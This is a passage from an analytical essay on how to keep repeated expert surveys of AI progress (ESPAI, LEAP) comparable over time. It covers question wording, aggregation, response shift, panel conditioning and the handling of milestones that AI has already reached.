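The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) is larger still. Since occupations are made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, while the 774 who answered the FAOL question gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

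If the organizers had asked only about HLMI in 2022 and replaced it with FAOL in 2023, they would have reported a 56-year delay, from 2060 to 2116, although the forecasts for both had moved earlier. Replacing FAOL with HLMI would have moved the date 117 years earlier, from 2164 to 2047.

The size of the gap depends on the probability level. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. A conversion between the two questions that was correct for the 50% date would therefore be badly wrong for the 10% date.

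Some of the difference at 50% comes from extrapolating far beyond the dates on the form. But respondents to the probability version also answered differently for 20 years ahead, a date that both forms include. Adamczewski's figures for that date show a median of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

The two questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". The organizers tell only the people who get the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption. This instruction can't explain much of the gap. Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years if nothing disrupts science. If that person also understands that HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

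chance of FAOL ≥ 30% × chance of no disruption

A respondent who answered 2% for FAOL would have to put the chance of no disruption at most at 2/30, or about 7%, and the chance of a major disruption at least at 93%.

The questions that come first may matter more. Before FAOL, respondents forecast when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about a job that will take a long time to automate could lead them to give a later date for FAOL. Grace and colleagues also suggest that some people may count physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task. Others may be forecasting when employers will adopt the machines, even though the question is only about feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may expect people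 to bar AI from at least one job, which would also mean they are ignoring the instruction about feasibility.

The definition, the instruction and the preceding questions all differ, so nobody can say how much each contributes. The organizers could measure the effect of the preceding questions by leaving them out for a random half of the respondents asked about FAOL.

ESPAI also allows a third estimate of when AI will reach human level. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same rate of progress, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL, but the estimate considers each area of AI separately and ignores any acceleration.

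### From three answers to one date

The curve that ESPAI's organizers fit to each person's three answers is a *gamma distribution*, which is often used for waiting times and has one adjustable number for its shape and one for its scale. With only two adjustable numbers, it can pass exactly through two of a person's answers but usually not all three. The organizers choose the curve that makes

(*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *q*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *q*₃)²

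as small as possible, where each *p* is a probability from the respondent's answers and each *q* is the curve's probability for the same year.

Some of the resulting curves fit badly. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, while the fitted curve gives 99.98%, which cuts the chance of it taking longer from one in ten to one in 5,000. But when Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three answers, the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

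How the organizers combine the curves matters much more. For each future year, they take the mean of everyone's probabilities, but they could have taken the median. Suppose three people give FAOL probabilities of 5%, 10% and 90% by 2060. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. The real FAOL answers for 2060 are similarly skewed, with a large majority near zero and a small group much higher. The skew reverses for distant years. By 2500, most respondents' probabilities are close to 100%, but a minority with low probabilities pulls the mean below the median.

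Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and pools the answers about HLMI and FAOL, with equal weight for each question.

| Questions and method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, exact curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski recalculated the FAOL date as 2110; the published date is 2116.) The pooled date of 2073 is 26 years later than the usual HLMI date, twice the shift between 2022 and 2023, with no change to the questionnaire's wording. But it is not clearly a better estimate. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence that the median is.

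He argues for pooling because people will quote a single date whatever the organizers do, and they tend to choose the early one. Of the 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and 13 gave neither. He also points out that the organizers already pool the year and probability versions, whose answers differ too. A pooled date is a reasonable headline, but it hides how much the answers depend on the question. A separate series for each version is better for following a trend.

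Organizers can undo a change in analysis by reprocessing the old answers, but even small changes can shift the results. The 2022 HLMI date moved from 2059 to 2060 because the organizers adjusted their code and cleaned the data better. Adamczewski wrote that AI Impacts planned to use his code for later waves. AI Impacts has since released the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title includes the phrase "sooner than we thought". Comparing the 2024 dates with earlier ones requires first checking that the same method produced both.

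### Edits that changed little

Other edits to ESPAI have had much smaller effects. For instance, adding an example about bias to the question on AI safety research made almost no difference. The four original examples were making algorithms easier to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formally verifying AI systems, and policy research. The addition could have changed answers, since some researchers may care about bias but have little interest in existential risk.

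The result is reassuring about one mild edit. The definition stayed the same, the new example appeared alongside four others, and people answered on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". The result provides little evidence about how edits affect answers to a question that asks for a number.

ESPAI's questions about human extinction or similar disempowerment ask for a number. In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions, which differed in the cause or period they named.

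| Cause and period | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for judging whether researchers consider the risk negligible. The shares who answered 10% or more differed little, at 47% and 51%, but because they fell on either side of half, the median doubled from 5% to 10%.

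The differences are still large enough to distort a trend. The mean was 3.2 points higher for "inability to control" than for "advances" (95% interval about 0.9 to 5.5 points), while the mean for each version moved by only about a point or less between the two waves. The "inability to control" version should have the lower probability, because any extinction caused by losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances. Yet it had the higher mean in 2022 as well.

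All respondents also divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for the question about extinction from AI advances. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for extinction from AI advances rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. If the organizers had replaced the broader question with the extinction question in 2023, they would have reported a rise from 14% to 16% instead of a fall to 9%. Matching medians in one wave are therefore weak evidence that two questions are interchangeable.

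### A factor of nearly a million

In the most extreme example, a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. Some respondents first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

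So AI researchers who answer 5% may really think the chance is tiny. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they meant tiny numbers too. Grace knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and even if others confirm it, the lower answers may not be more reliable.

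Researchers who had thought a lot about AI's effects on society gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. She also argues that if seeing other unlikely events permanently lowered people's estimates, the first group should have given lower numbers, because they would have come across such comparisons. Grace and colleagues add that researchers' training with numbers may protect them from this effect.

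The argument about whole numbers counts against the idea that people round a tiny probability up to 5%. It is weaker if respondents have no settled number in mind and choose one that seems small on the scale in front of them. 5 seems small on a scale from 0 to 100, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 seems enormous next to the odds of being struck by lightning. The comparison with people who have thought more about AI is also weak evidence because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, worry may have led them to think about it. ESPAI could settle much of this by giving the "1 in X" format to a few hundred randomly chosen researchers. Only some of them should see the lightning example, to separate the effects of the examples and the answer format, which Karger's team changed together.

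The experiment also shows why other examples may not be as harmless as the one about bias. An example research topic helps people understand a definition, while an example probability suggests to them what size of answer is normal.

### Which edits need a bridge

Changing the answer format is clearly risky. In randomized evidence from a large sample of researchers, it moved answers by more than the largest change between survey waves in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Organizers should treat reference figures and example probabilities as part of the answer format, because they can also suggest a number.

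Redefining the event is probably just as risky, but its effect is harder to isolate. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, so the 69-year gap between them can't be attributed to the definition alone. The extinction questions are a cleaner comparison, and changing the definition there moved the mean by about three points.

The evidence on time horizons is the weakest. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question lowered the mean by 1.8 points, with a 95% interval from a rise of 0.3 to a fall of 3.9. A limit that distant may exclude little of what respondents have in mind, so the result is almost no help in predicting the effect of replacing 40 years with 50 or 10. Until someone tests such a change, organizers should assume that it matters.

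Adding another example to a definition that already has several looks safe if the example contains no number and people answer on a verbal scale. Correcting a spelling mistake is presumably safer. But ESPAI's test of the bias example is a single case, and most of the other comparisons come from the same wave of that survey. It would be hard to get useful comparisons from smaller panels. If LEAP split its 339 experts between two versions of an extinction question, and their answers varied as much as those in ESPAI, the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about five points, so an effect of three points could easily go unnoticed.

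Organizers also can't use logic to predict which way an edit will move the answers. ESPAI's respondents gave a higher probability to the narrower extinction question than to the broader one. They also gave a later date for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although FAOL should come no later than HLMI. The same problem affects the 2019 survey's one-way comparison of milestones, which assumed that researchers would never expect a milestone to be publicly achieved before it was feasible.

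## Whether the same words keep the same meaning

Respondents may come to interpret a question differently even if its wording stays the same. Outdated details, such as an old price or a streetcar that no longer runs, are easy to spot on rereading, but a change in how respondents use the answer scale is much harder to notice.

### Three kinds of change

Organizational researchers met this problem when they surveyed people before and after training. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski and two colleagues distinguished three kinds of change. *Alpha change* is a real change in the thing measured, while the scale and the concept stay the same. In *beta change*, respondents recalibrate the scale, so the same number stands for a different amount. In *gamma change*, they redefine the concept. *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change* (Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein, 1984)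 gives the full definitions.

An economist who rates AI's importance in 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10 might answer 7 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. If her answer rose because she now expects AI to achieve more than she expected in 2025, that is alpha change.

But she may expect exactly the same future as before. Perhaps she uses electricity as her standard for an 8, and has since read that it took decades to change daily life. Electricity now impresses her less, so she would give AI an 8 for smaller effects, which is beta change. Or perhaps she used "importance" to mean economic growth and now includes AI's effects on war and friendship. This is gamma change, even if her forecasts for the economy, war and friendship have not changed.

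Readers of a forecasting survey usually want to know about alpha change. Beta and gamma change make the survey's error vary between waves, even though fixed wording is meant to keep it constant. Organizers can in principle correct for beta change by converting old scores into new ones. Gamma change is worse because the answers being compared are about different things.

### Response shift in health surveys

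Health researchers call this problem *response shift* and have studied it for decades. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) defines it as an effect that occurs whenever a change in the thing measured does not fully explain the change in the answers. The term goes back to a 1979 study of a program meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet said in interviews that the program had helped. The researchers suggested participants had changed their internal standard for dogmatism.

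Vanier and colleagues also give the example of a patient who rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. He then has a kidney stone attack, which changes his idea of the worst pain imaginable. His back hurts as much as before, but he now rates it at 3. Patients can also change how much weight they give to different parts of a concept, which health researchers call *reprioritization*. After a disabling car crash, for instance, friendships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical fitness.

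Response shift is common but usually small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, and 130 of them found at least one response shift. However, only 793 of the 4,868 effects they investigated (16%) showed one. When researchers asked patients to rate their earlier health again, the median recalibration was 0.22 standard deviations, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.10 to 0.38.

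These figures come from people describing their own bodies and may not apply to AI researchers' forecasts about the world. But an experience can also change AI researchers' standards. ChatGPT came out between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 waves, and it may have changed what some respondents mean by "human-level" as well as when they expect it to arrive.

### The parts of an AI question that can drift

The definition of HLMI requires "unaided machines" to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' interpretation of almost any part of that definition could change over time.

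"Unaided" presumably rules out human help. In 2016 few respondents had reason to wonder whether it also rules out web searches, other software or a page of instructions written by a person. Modern AI agents use all of these. A researcher who reads "unaided" as allowing them will tend to expect HLMI sooner than one who does not.

The word "machines", like "AI system" in other surveys, can mean a single trained model or a large team of models that check each other's work. Metaculus's questions on general AI require a single system. ESPAI's definition doesn't specify which, and respondents who start to picture teams will probably give earlier dates.

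The human worker is also changing. If translators produce twice as many pages with AI tools as they did without them, machines have to beat a faster translator. Respondents who compare machines with current workers therefore apply a higher standard in each wave.

The cost condition depends on wages as well as the price of computing. Cheaper computing brings machines closer to meeting it. But if competition from AI lowers translators' pay, it becomes harder for machines to do the work "more cheaply", even though they are no worse at it.

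Some of these drifts bring the date closer and others push it back, so they can cancel out. The forecast HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but researchers may not have been imagining the same event in both years.

### Pinning a definition to a year

Organizers can prevent some of this drift by *pinning* a definition, or tying it to a fixed date or object. The 2019 survey of AI researchers pinned its definition by comparing machines with the workers of 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) used professionals' performance in 2025 as its baseline. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

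Pinning keeps the human standard from rising. Suppose a good analyst writes 10 reports a month in 2025 and, with the help of AI, 20 a month in 2035. A system that writes 15 reports of the same quality a month passes under the pinned definition because it outperforms the 2025 analyst, even though it falls short of the 2035 analyst. Changes in the forecast then reflect what experts expect of AI, not of human workers.

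The institute tied only part of its definition to a specific year. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor, but the definition doesn't say which year's labor prices apply. If people charge $100 for a task, AI may cost up to $500. If AI competition halves the human price, the limit falls to $250, and a system that costs $400 no longer qualifies. By contrast, in Murphy and colleagues' three scenarios for AI progress in LEAP's first wave, a capability counts only if it costs no more than the salary of an appropriate professional in 2025.

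A fixed definition also helps only if people quote it accurately. In a footnote to the same 2026 report, the institute describes AGI more loosely, as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The top is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and the footnote leaves out both 2025 and cost.

The biggest weakness of pinning is that memories of the chosen year fade. AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. A panelist who is 40 in 2050 was 15 in 2025 and will know that year's professionals mainly from records. Some panelists will probably compare AI with the workers around them instead, and the definition will then drift much as an unpinned one does.

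Even people who remember 2025 may disagree about the standard. Generative AI was already assisting with about 4% of US work hours in late 2024, so "2025 performance" could mean what professionals achieved with or without those tools. Occupations that appear after 2025 have no 2025 performance. A pinned question may also lose its practical interest, because an employer choosing between people and machines in 2040 will not care how good the people were 15 years earlier.

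Organizers can reduce the problem of memory by preserving material from the year a question names. LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, refers to the problems as they stood in April 2025. If the benchmark's developer revises them, the institute plans to pay for tests of new models on the original set. Organizers could similarly store samples of professional work from 2025, with notes on how long each took, what it cost and which tools people used. That would be expensive and could cover only a small share of all tasks, but panelists in 2050 would not have to rely on memory alone.

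### LEAP's repeated question about 2040

LEAP's question about AI's impact by 2040 shows how hard it is to tell whether panelists have changed their beliefs or how they use a scale. Panelists answered it in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The question uses a ten-level scale from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, with each level representing a much larger impact than the one below. Panelists divide 100% among levels 5 to 10, each illustrated with examples.

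| Level | Name | Examples on the form |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Technology of the month | A leading brand of windshield wipers |
| 6 | Technology of the year | The VCR |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution |
| 10 | Epoch-defining event | The rise of humans |

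Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 levels, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The public's mean rose by only 0.07, from 7.18 to 7.25.

The most popular answers seem to have moved further, although counting top choices can exaggerate a small shift in probabilities. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%, and the superforecasters' most common choice went from level 7 to level 8. But someone who gave level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 35% chance would change their top choice by moving just one percentage point from level 7 to level 8.

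The experts' rise is unlikely to be due to chance. About a quarter of participants moved up or down by more than one level, which suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of around 0.9. If about 200 of the 264 participants were experts, their average change has a margin of error of about 0.12.

Recalibration is harder to dismiss. If panelists shifted their use of the scale by 0.22 standard deviations, the median in the health studies, their answers would move by 0.22 × 0.9, or about 0.2 levels, which is as much as the experts' entire rise. A shift of 0.43 standard deviations would be needed to produce the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 levels, and more than three quarters of the health estimates were smaller than that.

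Recalibration probably explains less than this. The form gives panelists fixed points of comparison, such as electricity, that a patient rating pain doesn't have. No event is known to have changed their idea of a level 8 technology within nine months, the way a kidney stone attack can change a patient's idea of level 8 pain. They also had reason to change their minds, since AI's benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations by the end of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

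Recalibration could also have hidden part of the change. As people get used to AI, they may demand more from it before they call it as important as electricity. In that case, their expectations rose by more than 0.20. Both groups probably came to expect a larger impact, but the experts' change could be close to zero or about twice the reported figure.

The institute considers the question "inherently subjective" and will not resolve it, so organizers can't learn more from the outcome, as they eventually could with many forecasts. Any check on the scale has to come from the respondents.

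### Tests for a shifted scale

The simplest test is to ask people to rate their earlier view again. Health researchers call this a *then-test*. In LEAP's case, panelists in the second wave would give their current forecast and then rate, on the scale as they now understand it, what they believed in summer 2025. The reported change splits into two parts:

new rating − old rating = (new rating − re-rating) + (re-rating − old rating)

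The first bracket estimates the change in belief, and the second estimates recalibration. If an expert said 7.9 in 2025, says 8.1 now, and re-rates the old view at 8.0, the change in belief and recalibration each account for half of the 0.2 rise.

However, the test depends on memory. *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* distinguishes random errors of recall, which can raise or lower people's account of their past, from errors that mostly go one way. Averaging over many people removes much of the random error but none of the one-sided error. Vanier and colleagues describe one way one-sided errors can arise. People may judge their present state, decide how much they have probably changed, and work out their past state from that. An expert who thinks "everyone has become more impressed by AI" may therefore remember being more skeptical than they were, in which case the test will overstate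 the change in belief.

Schmitt and colleagues had 110 students rate a course early in the term and again around the first exam. The second time, the students also rated how they had felt in the first week. On average, they remembered the course as better than they had rated it at the start. Their standards may have shifted, or they may have misremembered. The researchers used three methods to separate the kinds of change in these ratings. Two gave fairly similar results, but the third, which also uses ratings of an ideal course, gave rather different ones.

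LEAP could rely less on memory than most surveys, because its panelists explain their forecasts in writing. The organizers could show each panelist their own explanation from 2025, with any numbers removed, and ask what rating it would deserve today. Experts' explanations average 92 words, so some would be too short to help.

Organizers can avoid relying on memory by using *anchoring vignettes*, short fixed cases that everyone rates in each wave. One might read: "In 2040, AI does half of all office work, average incomes are 20% higher than in 2025, and unemployment is 8%." Because the case never changes, a shift in its average rating suggests that people are using the scale differently. If the rating of this case rose by 0.1 while the panel's forecast rose by 0.2, about half of the forecast's rise would reflect a change in belief.

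The correction assumes that people judge the fixed vignette and their own forecast by the same standard. It also fails if the vignette becomes dated. A vignette in which AI "writes code like a junior programmer" would become dated because junior programmers' work is changing. Descriptions of incomes and unemployment should last longer. Panelists could also rate a past technology such as the telephone, whose history up to 2025 is settled. Vignettes also work in a repeated cross-section such as ESPAI, where few respondents have an earlier view to re-rate.

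Researchers can find out why a rating has shifted by interviewing respondents as they answer and asking them to think aloud. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative health studies, found that patients recalibrated by comparing themselves with their own past health or with people in poorer health. Similar interviews with 15 or 20 AI researchers in each wave could reveal whether they think an "unaided" machine may search the web. The answers can help the organizers decide which vignette to write, though the sample is too small to show how much a new interpretation of the word has moved the average.

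Written explanations can provide similar evidence with less effort. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of "effective compute", which reflects both better algorithms and more computing power, would triple before 2029. They defined the terms as carefully as they could, but some participants' explanations still suggested different readings. To check whether meanings have changed between waves, the same people should sort the explanations from both waves without knowing which wave each came from. Otherwise a change in the sorting could look like a change in meaning, as it did in the study of Detroit residents. Explanations won't reveal a shift that everyone takes for granted, because few people write down what they mean by "machine".

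### The effect of having answered before

Answers can also shift because respondents have taken part before, an effect called *panel conditioning*. This is hard to measure because people who stay in a panel differ from those who leave, so a simple comparison between experienced and new respondents mixes the two effects.

In *Panel Conditioning in Longitudinal Social Science Surveys*, Halpern-Manners (2013) avoided this problem using the General Social Survey (GSS), which began interviewing people repeatedly in 2006. He compared the 2008 answers of 1,536 people who had joined in 2006 with those of 1,581 who joined in 2008. Both groups included only people who completed at least their first two interviews, so neither included people who dropped out after the first.

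Of 297 items, 35 differed at the 5% significance level, while chance alone would produce about 15. After a correction for the number of tests, 18 remained significant at a threshold that allows about one in ten to be false. As a check, Halpern-Manners looked at 19 items that were new to both groups. Only one differed at the 5% level, and none did after the correction.

| Answer in 2008 | Interviewed before | New to the survey |
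|---|---|---|
| Refused to give information about their phone | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| Consider public assistance for Black Americans about right | 53.5% | 43.6% |
| Have a higher standard of living than their parents | 66.2% | 59.5% |
| Knew the source of radioactivity | 84.8% | 79.4% |
| Knew whether antibiotics kill viruses | 65.6% | 59.4% |

The knowledge questions are weaker evidence because neither difference held up after the correction. But experienced respondents also did better on two other science questions, and they may have looked up the answers after their first interview. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche later published the analysis in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey* (2017) and concluded that at least some items are affected by this bias.

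Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*, however, reports little evidence that conditioning affected estimates from Pew's own national panel. NORC, which runs the GSS, says conditioning can even make answers more accurate because people have had time to think about the topic.

LEAP surveys its panel every month, whereas GSS respondents waited two years between interviews. Halpern-Manners found in a separate experiment that conditioning tends to be strongest when surveys are close together. By the eighth wave, a LEAP panelist could have completed seven surveys about AI. Experts took a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three waves. At that rate, the panelist would have spent about five hours forecasting, often with charts and background figures on the page.

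If those hours persuaded panelists that AI will matter more, they really did change their minds, but experts outside the panel may not have. The small rise among the public suggests that repeated surveys don't raise everyone's ratings by 0.2, though experts may respond differently. To check, the institute could recruit new experts for a later wave and ask them the same question. It should compare them with established panelists only after the following wave, when it knows which newcomers have stayed.

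## What to do with a question that has already come true

In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series of Poker champion. ESPAI's organizers kept every task from 2016 in their 2022 survey, so they again asked AI researchers how long it would take AI to play well enough to win that tournament. The median answer was five years, up from three in 2016, when no program could yet do it.

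The blogger Scott Alexander describes this case in *Through a Glass Darkly* and lists the median answers for all 32 original tasks. The expected date moved later for 27 of them between 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues report a similar pattern for 18 tasks, with the newer surveys giving a later date than in 2016 for 15 and an earlier one for three. One would expect dates to move earlier, because AI advanced quickly over those years.

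### Why the dates moved later

Part of the shift to later dates is arithmetic, because respondents can hardly answer with a negative number of years. The 2016 median for poker corresponded to 2019. Even if everyone in 2022 had known about Pluribus and answered zero, the date would have moved to 2022. Eight of the 32 tasks had 2016 dates earlier than 2022, so their dates could only move later, whatever respondents knew.

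Round numbers account for another eight. In Levermore's (2023) table of the 2016 medians, 15 of the 32 are exactly ten years. In 2022, by Alexander's figures, 16 were exactly five years. If a task's median fell from ten years to five, its predicted date moved from 2026 to 2027, even though researchers had halved their estimate of the wait.

Researchers may have forecast five years for something AI had already done because they read a harder task into the question. Forecasting surveys rarely ask about things that have already happened, so a respondent who knew about Pluribus might have assumed that the organizers meant something more, such as winning the live tournament against thousands of entrants. Alexander tested this idea with tasks that AI had not achieved when the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and the judges in Alexander's comparison decided that it met five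 of the milestones. Respondents had no reason to read a harder task into those questions, yet their median forecasts ran from four to ten years. Across the whole 2022 list, the median was five years both for the nine tasks that Alexander marks as achieved and for the other 23.

This is good evidence against a suspected trick, but researchers may have held every task, achieved or not, to a higher standard than the judges did. One of the five milestones was giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer, and a researcher might not consider ChatGPT's replies good. The judges did not always agree with each other either. Levermore decided in February 2023 that AI could not yet write a high school history essay that would earn high marks, while Alexander counts that task as achieved in 2023. Alexander's own tables differ on two more tasks, transcribing accented speech and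 creating video of a scene from a new angle. Such disagreements are less likely over poker.

Respondents may also not have known the state of the art. ESPAI gives each person four tasks at random, so a robotics specialist may have to make a forecast about poker. Outdated notes in some task descriptions can add to the problem. In 2023, one of the Atari items still described an early system that had needed hundreds of hours of play, though the poker item has no such note.

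In 2016, at least, researchers seem to have known roughly which tasks AI would achieve sooner. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their forecasts, and the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the forecasts among the tasks. For 2022, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon researchers expected AI to achieve a task and whether it had done so. That result covers less than a year of progress, and ChatGPT accounts for five of the nine achievements, so it is only weak evidence that the later respondents knew less.

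Alexander's preferred explanation is habit. Platt's Law, named for Charles Platt, holds that forecasters always put transformative AI about 30 years away. If ESPAI's respondents had given the same number of years in both surveys, the dates would have moved six years later, but the median date moved only three. The most common answer also changed from ten years to five, so researchers did not repeat one number, though they clearly favored a few round ones.

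These explanations can combine. Grace and colleagues estimate that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes. Someone who has never heard of Pluribus and has a minute to answer will probably write a round number, which seems the best explanation for the poker answers. Stricter standards probably matter more for essays and open-ended questions. ESPAI could check with a split ballot in which half of the people who get the poker item first read a sentence about Pluribus. If they answer zero while the others answer five, the others didn't know about it. If both groups answer five, they have a harder task in mind. AI Impacts already has test respondents talk through their answers aloud when it develops questions, and it could do the same for tasks that AI has already achieved.

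### Why "feasible" is hard to settle

ESPAI counts a task as *feasible* once a leading lab could do it within a year, and organizers can rarely tell when that happened. If a lab demonstrates a skill in June after eight months of work, the skill was feasible by the previous October at the latest, but a richer lab might have managed it years earlier. If nobody demonstrates the skill, as with Angry Birds, the question stays open. The 2016 respondents gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best players within six years. No AI had done so by 2023, but that does not prove them wrong. Because a feasibility question can turn out true but almost never false, a forecasting platform might void it.

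Levermore dealt with this by counting only public achievements. To allow for the lab's year of work, he compared the state of AI in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% interval from 7 to 15 that reflects his uncertainty about how many had already been achieved. By his estimate, researchers had expected about nine, so their forecasts look accurate if the true number is 10, slightly too high if it is 7 and far too low if it is 15.

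Three mathematics items show how much can depend on a phrase.

| ESPAI item | Median date, 2016 | Median date, 2022 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | As good as the best human entrants |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Routine and autonomous; the AI also generates the theorems |
| Long-unsolved problem | Not asked | Not asked | Solves one from a list with no more human input |

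The last item first appeared in 2023 and gives the Millennium Prize problems as an example. At the time, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved such a problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The item has come true on any ordinary reading, but it rules out further human input, so a strict reader could still ask how much people guided the work.

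The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates. Models that can prove a conjecture specialists had failed to prove for 35 years can almost certainly match its best entrants, and ESPAI's definition doesn't require any lab to have a model take the exam. It is harder to tell whether the item on publishable theorems has come true. That item requires AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and to do so routinely, but people had stated the local smoothing conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis long before AI proved them. The item also refers to what top journals publish "today", so the standard can change with each wave of the survey.

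Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates for the Putnam and the publishable theorems moved toward the present by 24 and 29 years, more than for any other task. Alexander is right that these outliers distort the average, but they were also the tasks on which researchers had most sensibly changed their minds.

### How dropped items distort a trend

Organizers who remove achieved tasks from a list change the list's average forecast. Suppose that in 2024 experts expect five milestones in 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 years, which is 7.8 years on average. By 2026, AI has reached the first milestone on schedule, and experts expect the others in 1, 3, 8 and 18 years. Nobody has changed their mind, so the average wait should be two years shorter and the average date should be the same. But if organizers remove the achieved milestone, the average wait is 7.5 years, only 0.3 years shorter than before.

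| Treatment of the achieved milestone in 2026 | Average wait | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| (First survey, 2024) | 7.8 years | 2031.8 |
| Count it as zero years away | 6.0 years | 2032.0 |
| Drop it | 7.5 years | 2033.5 |
| Replace it with one 15 years away | 9.0 years | 2035.0 |
| Enter its actual date, 2025 | 5.8 years | 2031.8 |

If the organizers drop the milestone, the experts appear to have become 1.7 years more pessimistic, and if they replace it with a harder one, 3.2 years. The organizers get the right answer only by using the date the milestone was actually reached, which they don't need to ask anyone for.

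The organizers could instead compare only the four milestones that appear in both surveys. Their average wait falls from 9.5 years to 7.5, which is correct here because everything is on schedule. But this method goes wrong when there are surprises. Suppose that in 2024 experts expect two milestones in 2029. In 2026 AI has reached one of them, three years early, and experts now expect the other in 2032, three years late. The average date is still 2029, but if the organizers drop the achieved milestone, the remaining one shows a three-year delay. When AI advances quickly, the tasks that stay on a list are increasingly those where its progress has been slower than expected.

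ESPAI avoids most of this because its organizers dropped no old tasks and left the new ones out of the comparison between 2022 and 2023, which is an advantage of keeping achieved tasks. The average still has a small bias, because an achieved task can't count as less than zero years away. If researchers had correctly answered zero for ten of the 32 repeated tasks in both surveys, the dates for those ten would have moved about a year later, shifting the average about 0.3 years later, but the average actually moved one year earlier.

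### Events that outrun the survey

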